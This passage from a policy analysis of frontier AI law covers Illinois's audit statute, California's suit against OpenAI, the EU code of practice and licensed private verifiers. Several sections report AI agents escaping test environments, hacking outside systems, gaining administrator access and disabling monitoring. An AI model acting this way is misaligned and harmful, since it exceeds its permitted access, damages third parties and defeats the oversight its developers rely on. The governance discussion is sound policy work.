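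Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. The White House Accord has neither kind of rule. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

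| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the safety policy and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main addition | First duty to follow a published policy | A dedicated office | Outside checks on compliance |

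A 2025 California Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final act requires no audits, while Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have.

An auditor could find breaches that an attorney general might never hear about. If a developer's policy promises to monitor every model under test, the auditor can ask for the records and see whether somebody switched the monitoring off for a week. In California, the state would probably learn of this only from an employee or the developer. The audit raises p, the chance of detection, but it doesn't make the policy stricter. A company that never promised to monitor its tests could pass every year, unless the auditor found that it had neglected one of the subjects its policy must cover.

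Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them, but Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". The three laws are similar enough that a developer can probably meet most of their requirements with one policy. Companies based in California will also have to satisfy Illinois's auditors. Any one of these states can therefore improve the norm for the whole country without waiting for the other two, but it can also impose its mistakes on the whole country.

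### California sues OpenAI

California's most important case against an AI developer so far relies on laws much older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The two claims, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), don't cite SB 53 either. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

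The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while deliberately removing safeguards and running the tests in an environment the models could escape. In the weeks before the attack, according to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and that its agents gained administrator access to some of the company's critical systems.

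According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that in one of the more serious cases, in June, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

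OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. Myrow reports that OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

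Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so OpenAI is right that it is not alone. But a shared problem doesn't excuse a company that took too little care or misdescribed its precautions. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The state wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far larger if it counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading statement. Either way, an order for safer testing would probably matter more than the money. Engadget reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing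 environments. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could also produce a fuller account of what happened, although a settlement might prevent that.

These remedies may help explain why the state turned to older laws, which allow broader claims and broader orders than SB 53. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and its ban on false statements by developers covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with their safety policies.

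The claim about misleading statements gives developers another reason to promise less. It may also make them publish less, since the complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports, including a report that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. The nuisance claim, by contrast, concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created, whatever the company said about it, so a developer could not avoid such a claim by deleting a sentence from its policy. If the state wins on nuisance, the objection that companies promise less when their promises are binding will be weaker.

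Like an FTC order, a court order could freeze a safeguard, for example by requiring a kind of monitoring that models later learned to evade. An order that required a company to keep its agents away from other people's systems, and to prove regularly that its method works, would need fewer corrections.

### Regulating the company or the model

The July attack involved an unreleased model, so a law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered it. A year earlier, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Laws would select companies, for example by how much they spend on AI research and development, and regulate how those companies behave across all their work.

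One of their reasons is that the properties of a dangerous model change quickly, whereas the companies at the frontier are few, large and easy to identify. Another is that much of the risk does not come from a single finished model. A company may guard its research secrets badly or let an unreleased model run its computers, and neither would trigger a review tied to a model's release. A spending test also spares start-ups and academics, whom a compute threshold might eventually cover as computing gets cheaper.

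The main objection is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying methods that larger ones paid to discover. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A company might also split itself up to stay below a revenue threshold, so SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue in the total.

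SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its duties on internal use, whistleblowers and safety policies apply to the company, but only once the company crosses the compute threshold. A developer with $10 billion in revenue that reached the frontier with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not be covered. The revenue test can only narrow the law's coverage, so it can't make up for a compute threshold that has become inaccurate.

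The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on these definitions by 1 January 2027 and review the definitions every year after that. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override, or pre-empt, all three laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Bonta wrote to congressional leaders opposing the ban, according to *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself cancel a state law; only an act of Congress or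 a court ruling can do that. Apparently neither has displaced SB 53, and Illinois passed its own law seven months after the order.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and its incident-reporting rule can be replaced without action by the Legislature. If a federal incident-reporting rule is at least roughly as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow that rule instead. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would also be violating California law. This avoids duplicate paperwork without leaving a gap in the reporting requirements.

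For the rest of the act, much depends on whether Congress sets a minimum or a maximum standard. A federal minimum modelled on SB 53 would extend its duties to developers nationwide and still let Illinois require audits. A federal maximum with the same text would override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place, and a state that found a better safeguard would have to persuade Congress to allow it.

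## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers advanced AI in all 27 member states. Legislators divided the rules into three layers to avoid fixing particular safety tests in law. The Act sets broad duties, a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them, and technical standards are supposed to replace the code later. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the duties that apply to general-purpose models, a few weeks after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of their tests.

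### Duties, code and standards

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are meant to be the most capable ones. The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is only a first filter. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act doesn't name a test for any of these duties.

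The code fills in the detail with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show compliance by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes.

Lawyers describe that benefit in different ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it a "presumption of conformity", but Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* quotes the code's own statement that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Act reserves the formal presumption for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A signatory therefore has an accepted way to argue that it complies, but the AI Office,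 the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can still find that it broke the law.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties as one that does, and must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

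The third layer, harmonised standards, is mostly missing. *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since updated) reports that standard-setting under the AI Act began in May 2023 and should finish in 2026. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models seems to have appeared yet.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand commenters

The Commission chose 13 independent experts, rather than developers or legislators, to write the code, and they took comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and finished on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

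The code became less prescriptive during drafting. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 16 commitments on safety and security, while the final version has ten. The third draft also dropped the performance indicators of an earlier one, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final text cut detail on risk frameworks and relied more on principles. Schuett and colleagues would have governments start with roughly this kind of principle-based approach, but the code also has the weakness they expected. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that it requires measurable risk tiers but gives companies too little guidance on turning them into a working system.

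The Commission declared the code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

### What a signatory has to do

Under the safety and security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a signatory training a new model runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time training compute doubles. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, builds scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before it proceeds.

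Much of this resembles what frontier developers had already promised in their safety policies, but the chapter goes further in at least three respects.

Companies had chosen which dangers to track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Anthropic later removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The code requires signatories to assess four risks whatever their own policies contain: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) objects that this list mostly follows the concerns of AI safety researchers and has almost nothing on fundamental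 rights.

Before the code, outside testing depended on separate agreements that either side could end. Signatories must now have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, and the chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. A company may skip this testing only if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account. After release, signatories must give outside researchers free access to the model and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

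Companies used to publish safety reports when they were ready, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A signatory to the code must give the AI Office a report by the day of release, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can provide an interim report and submit the full one up to 15 business days late. Signatories must also log what changed and why whenever they update a policy or report, which would cover the omissions Zhu found in developers' announcements.

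The public gets much less. Companies must publish summaries only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. California's law is stricter on this point.

The chapter also preserves, at least on paper, something close to the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The chapter makes no general exception for a company whose rivals are careless, although it waives the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company that believes pausing alone would make the world less safe might try to write that belief into its criteria, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept it.

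### Who signed, and who refused

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Mistral had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety policy but, according to Stelling and colleagues, had not done so. By signing the code, it committed to writing one for any model with systemic risk.

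Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He had a point, although the code officially adds no obligations. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but the requirement to bring in independent evaluators comes from the code. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, nevertheless described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the AI Office takes the same view, Meta will have to arrange outside tests or show that an alternative works equally well. The code would then be nearly binding without any change in the law.

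xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and called the copyright chapter an overreach. That same summer, xAI removed the specific capability thresholds from its published safety policy, although the chapter it had signed requires measurable tiers. The company may have given the AI Office a fuller document, but outsiders can't check.

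### Large fines and a small office

The Commission's powers are much greater than California's. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. It can also impose fines, which cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts at a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, whereas the limit under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027.

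In the two-developer game, F is therefore large, but p, the chance that the AI Office notices a breach, is uncertain. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission then added 38 people when enforcement began, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Even if all 38 joined the safety staff, the total would be 78, short of the 100 that the drafters of the safety chapter had recommended a year earlier. They had also warned that nobody in the office was responsible for tracking where frontier research was heading.

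The office can also learn of problems through a secure channel it has opened for whistleblowers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it.

### Questions, and more questions

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with developers since 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them a "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

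The European Commission first used those powers within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company risks a fine if its answers are wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the AI Office can follow up with its own evaluation of the model.

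The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the office had found the documents they voluntarily supplied to be insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the two had reported incidents, as they must, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

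The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, gives the fullest account of what officials want to know. They asked about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what the company had changed as a result. A panel of independent scientists helped write the questions. The Commission had apparently not fined anyone or restricted a model by then.

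OpenAI chose what METR and Redwood could see of the Hugging Face attack and for how many days, but it risks a fine if it leaves any of the Commission's questions unanswered. The requests have therefore already applied pressure that the voluntary arrangements could not, although three months of letters may look timid after such serious incidents. The answers are confidential, so the public may learn less from them than it did from METR.

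### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the lawyers Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the summer's tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the exemption more narrowly. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

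On that reading, the law applies only once the model escapes, so it doesn't cover the earlier precautions that might have prevented the escape. The Commission can answer that Article 55 of the Act expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. This helps its case when a model later goes on sale, but less so for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI attributed mainly to an internal research model that may never reach a customer.

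The code is clearer. Signatories agreed to manage risks during development as well as after release, to isolate their models so that the models can't copy themselves out, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. If the attack counted as such a breach, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, ten days earlier than under SB 53. Virkkunen has confirmed that the companies reported incidents, but not when they did so.

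But the fines apply only to breaches of the Act. If a court decides that the Act does not cover testing, OpenAI's promises about testing in the code will be about as enforceable as its promises to the White House. The AI Office could not fix this by revising the code, because only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend the Act. As with SB 1047, the scope of the law may be harder to correct than the tests.

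### Can the code keep up?

The drafters tried to write a code that would keep up with research without being amended. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond what most developers accept as best practice. If researchers built a better test, a signatory that kept using the old one would be departing from the code. The wording also makes the standard harder to erode, because developers can't lower it simply by all doing less. But a departure would be difficult to prove, because the AI Office would have to show that the new test was the state of the art, and the company's experts would probably know more about it than the officials.

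Some parts of the code are more fixed. The security appendix lists particular measures, such as 256-bit encryption, though a company may replace them with others that achieve the same objective. The glossary describes the outside attackers a company should expect as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. As AI makes hacking cheaper, €1 million may soon buy far more hacking than ten professionals could do, and the budget and team size would then no longer describe the same level of threat.

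Under Article 56, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate" revisions to the code, particularly as standards emerge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* provides for a review at least every two years. The safety chapter's drafters had also asked for emergency updates that could take effect at once in exceptional cases. The Commission seems not to have revised the code, even after the events of July, and the first review is not due until the summer of 2027. It is therefore too early to tell whether this arrangement can keep the code from freezing.

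Signatories must sign again after an update, and they may withdraw. A stricter code could therefore lose some signatories, which gives developers informal influence over every revision. The Commission could counter this by approving the code through an implementing act, a binding decision taken with the member states, which would give the code general validity across the EU. Developers would then find it harder to avoid the code, but revising it would probably take longer.

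Standards could be even slower to update. Once harmonised standards for these models exist, companies that follow them will be formally presumed to comply with the law. The code doesn't offer this presumption, so companies will have good reason to switch. A standards body that needs three years or more to agree on a text may then determine how quickly Europe's safety tests can improve.

### The Omnibus: learning or retreat?

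Another part of the AI Act has already changed. Most of its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, days before that deadline. The package postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enacted rules can therefore change within about eight months, faster than people who worry about frozen laws might expect.

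A more charitable reading of the delay is that the EU learned that companies need standards telling them how to comply, and those standards were late. A duty that nobody knows how to meet is more likely to produce paperwork and lawsuits than safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the original proposal tied the delay to the readiness of the standards and did not change the powers over general-purpose models. The same package also added rules, which a legislature that was simply retreating would be unlikely to do. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect less than a year after the Commission opened an investigation into such images from xAI's Grok.

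On a less charitable reading, the Commission gave in to pressure from companies. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that companies were already asking for a delay by July 2025. The Commission refused, then proposed one four months later. Companies also help write the standards, so a delay that depends on late standards can reward companies that did not hurry to finish them. People whose job applications these systems reject will wait 16 months longer for protection.

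Both accounts are probably partly right, since the standards were late and the industry did want more time. The EU learned that it was not ready to apply these duties. It can't have learned from experience that they were badly designed, because most of them had never applied. If the standards are in place by December 2027 and the duties start on time, the delay will look like a sensible correction, but a second postponement would be much harder to defend.

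The change is also only weak evidence that the rules won't freeze. Postponing a duty is easier than replacing it, since companies that dislike the rule will support the delay and legislators need not agree on anything better. Replacing an outdated requirement with a stronger one over the objections of the companies bound by it would be a harder test, which the EU has not yet faced with either the Act or the code.

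## Private verifiers licensed by the state

A government can avoid writing the wrong safety test into law by letting someone else choose the test. SB 53 and the EU's code leave much of that choice to developers, who have an incentive to choose easy tests. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give the choice to government-licensed private companies that compete for developers' business. They call this a regulatory market. California passed a much weaker version in September 2026.

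### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets*. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private verifiers that can show their methods achieve this result. Every company the law covers must hire one, though it can switch to another. The verifier writes the detailed requirements and checks that the company meets them. The government audits the verifiers and can suspend or revoke their licences.

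Hadfield and Clark think officials struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements for AI, but they object to letting industry bodies settle questions such as how much risk the public should bear. Under their scheme, governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would work out how to measure and reduce it.

One of their examples concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which frontier developers had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license only companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make toxins on an official list. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise that standard as they learned how well the licensed companies performed.

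China has taken the opposite approach. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions their model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. A developer can easily tell whether it complies, but its model might still answer a dangerous question that nobody thought to put in the bank.

### Why it might avoid freezing

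In the earlier invented example, a law required a test that caught 60 of every 100 dangerous failures in its first year and only 20 in its second, when a newer test would have caught 70. Suppose the law instead required verifiers to catch at least 50 of every 100, by any method. Each year, officials would give every verifier some models with planted faults and count how many of the faults it found.

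In the second year, a verifier that still used the old test would find 20 faults and could lose its licence. A rival that had adopted the new test would find 70 and keep its licence. Developers would have to move to the rival, without the legislature having to act. If another verifier later found just as many faults at half the price, it could win clients from both, so verifiers would have a reason to invest in better methods.

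The required result can still become outdated. A verifier could meet the standard for biological toxins and still overlook a model that breaks out of its test environment, as several models did in the summer of 2026. Public goals probably change less often than testing methods, but officials would still have to notice when a goal no longer covered the main danger.

### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed two acts on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for approving these verifiers and procedures for suspending them or ending their approval. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A verifier may take payment from the developer it assesses,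 but the payment can't depend on the result.

The state approves the verifiers but does not approve models. The act doesn't create a safety certificate or set a level of safety that a model must reach, and developers don't have to hire a verifier. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could offer a good audit as evidence that it had taken care, but the court could still find that it had not.

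The other act, AB 1405, regulates auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the same agency may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not review its own work or have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It is unclear whether friendships of the kind METR has disclosed would count. The auditor must describe any important gaps in its access, but it gives its report to the developer, and the act does not require anyone to publish it. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

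Neither act names a safety test. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practices change, which it can do without going back to the Legislature. AB 1405 is slightly more rigid, because auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. An auditor with a better but unfamiliar test might also have to run the standard one.

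The verifiers may also have few clients. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a June draft of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, despite several attempts. Demand may come mainly from elsewhere, including Illinois, where yearly audits become mandatory in 2028.

### What the earlier drafts offered

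The first draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to hire a verifier. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a developer sued for injury or property damage would have had a defence if a verifier had certified its model, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally. In the committee's example, a company puts certified self-driving software on the road despite noticing serious safety problems, and a car kills a pedestrian. The family could not have held the company or the software's developer liable. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, counted itself among the handful of organisations qualified to become verifiers.

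The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. A later version dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission. By June 2026, the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and another for models that went well beyond it. Legislators later removed the commission too, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

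Removing the legal shield protected victims, but it also removed the main incentive to hire a verifier. The final act also dropped some of the protection against freezing. In the first draft, a verifier's approval expired after three years, and the attorney general could revoke it earlier if new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The final act directs the agency to consider factors such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and doubts about competence, but it doesn't mention obsolete methods or harm caused by certified models. The agency might still treat reliance on an obsolete test as a sign of incompetence.

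AB 1405 became weaker in a similar way. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final act bars them only while the audit is under way.

### When developers choose the lenient verifier

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that verifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards, a long-standing complaint about credit rating agencies. To see when this would happen, suppose two licensed verifiers offer the same approval, but the strict one charges more and finds more problems, which the developer must fix before release. Suppose also that a serious accident would cost the developer $500 million, an invented figure.

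| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fee, repairs and delay | $22 million | $4 million |
| Chance of a serious accident | 1% | 3% |
| Developer's expected loss from accidents | $5 million | $15 million |
| Developer's total expected cost | $27 million | $19 million |

The developer saves $8 million by choosing the lenient verifier. If an accident would also cost the public $5 billion, that choice raises the public's expected loss from $50 million to $150 million.

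The strict verifier costs $18 million more and lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points, so it is cheaper overall only if an accident would cost the developer more than $900 million (18 ÷ 0.02). A legal shield makes the problem worse. If it cut the developer's loss from an accident to $100 million, the verifier's cost plus the expected accident loss would be $23 million with the strict verifier and $7 million with the lenient one, and the developer would save $16 million by choosing the lenient one.

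The threat of revoking licences can change which verifier developers choose. Suppose that when the lenient verifier loses its licence, its clients must withdraw their models until the strict one has checked them, which costs each client $40 million. If the chance of revocation is q, the expected cost of choosing the lenient verifier is 19 + 40q million dollars. The strict verifier costs $27 million, so developers will prefer it only if they expect more than a one in five chance of revocation. If approvals stayed valid after the verifier lost its licence, the threat would not affect their choice.

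The government could instead assign verifiers at random. Half the developers would get the strict one, and the average chance of an accident would fall from 3% to 2%. It would fall to 1% only if officials also removed or reformed the lenient verifier. Verifiers could no longer win clients by being lenient or by inventing a better test, so random assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on. Officials could restore some competition by giving more work to verifiers that did well in government audits.

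A pollution experiment in Gujarat, India, offers some evidence for assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose them. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show that assignment alone would work. Inspectors can also recheck a factory's emissions far more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is.

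Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests paying evaluators from government money or a pooled fund so that they don't depend financially on any one developer. But if each developer still chose its own evaluator, a lenient one would attract more work.

### Can a government tell which verifier is lenient?

Hadfield and Clark reply that verifiers in a regulatory market would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any verifier that missed the government's target would lose its licence. They acknowledge that this threat must be credible. Officials need enough expertise to judge results and enough licensed verifiers to be able to close one. Officials may also have to limit each verifier's share of the market and make it easy for companies to switch.

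The reply works well for self-driving cars, which make so many trips that officials can compare accident rates, but less well for rare catastrophes. If the lenient verifier in the example approved ten models in a year, each with a 3% chance of an accident, the chance of no accident would be 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 74%. For the strict verifier, with a 1% chance per model, it would be 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. Most years would pass without an accident under either, so officials would learn little about the verifiers by waiting for one.

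Governments would have to test the verifiers directly, such as by planting faults for them to find. This requires people who can build realistic faults, but the reason for having a regulatory market is that governments lack such expertise. Testing would also cost money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the registry, which included no such tests.

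The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. If three verifiers shared six developers equally, each would have two clients, and a verifier that angered one client could lose half its income. If the government revoked one verifier's licence, developers would have only two left to choose from.

Nobody has yet tried a regulatory market on frontier AI. California's acts will not test the idea much, because they do not set a required result or require developers to hire a verifier.

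### Standards, incentives and evidence

Miles Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI requires an agreed standard for what is safe enough, incentives for companies to meet it, and evidence that they do. The three depend on one another. An auditor with no standard to apply can report what a developer did but not whether it was enough, and developers with no incentive to comply can ignore the standard or decline the audit. SB 813 mainly helps provide evidence of compliance.

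Brundage would prefer federal fines as the main incentive, but he also wants pressure from insurers, investors and large customers, partly because a developer would find it harder to capture several independent groups. This private pressure matters a great deal under SB 813. An insurer, for example, might offer a lower premium to a developer that had passed an audit, but it would first need to know how thorough the audit was.

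A 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Brundage and co-authors proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. After a short audit of material the company has selected, an auditor can conclude that the material supports the company's claims, but can't rule out that the company withheld something or changed the model a week later. To rule that out, the auditor would need lasting access across the company, including to records that staff could not alter unnoticed. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI would probably fall near the bottom of the scale. A law could require a given level without naming any test, though the levels would need revision as auditors learned how companies and models could deceive them.

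### The federal bills

A federal proposal comes closer than California's to a regulatory market. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and staff. It would check whether the developer had obeyed the law and whether its safety policy was adequate, so a developer could not satisfy the verifier merely by keeping weak promises. The centre could revoke licences and refer cases to the attorney general.

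| | Regulatory market | SB 813, first draft | SB 813, as enacted | Great American AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | Government | State attorney general | Government Operations Agency | Federal centre |
| Must developers hire one? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if large |
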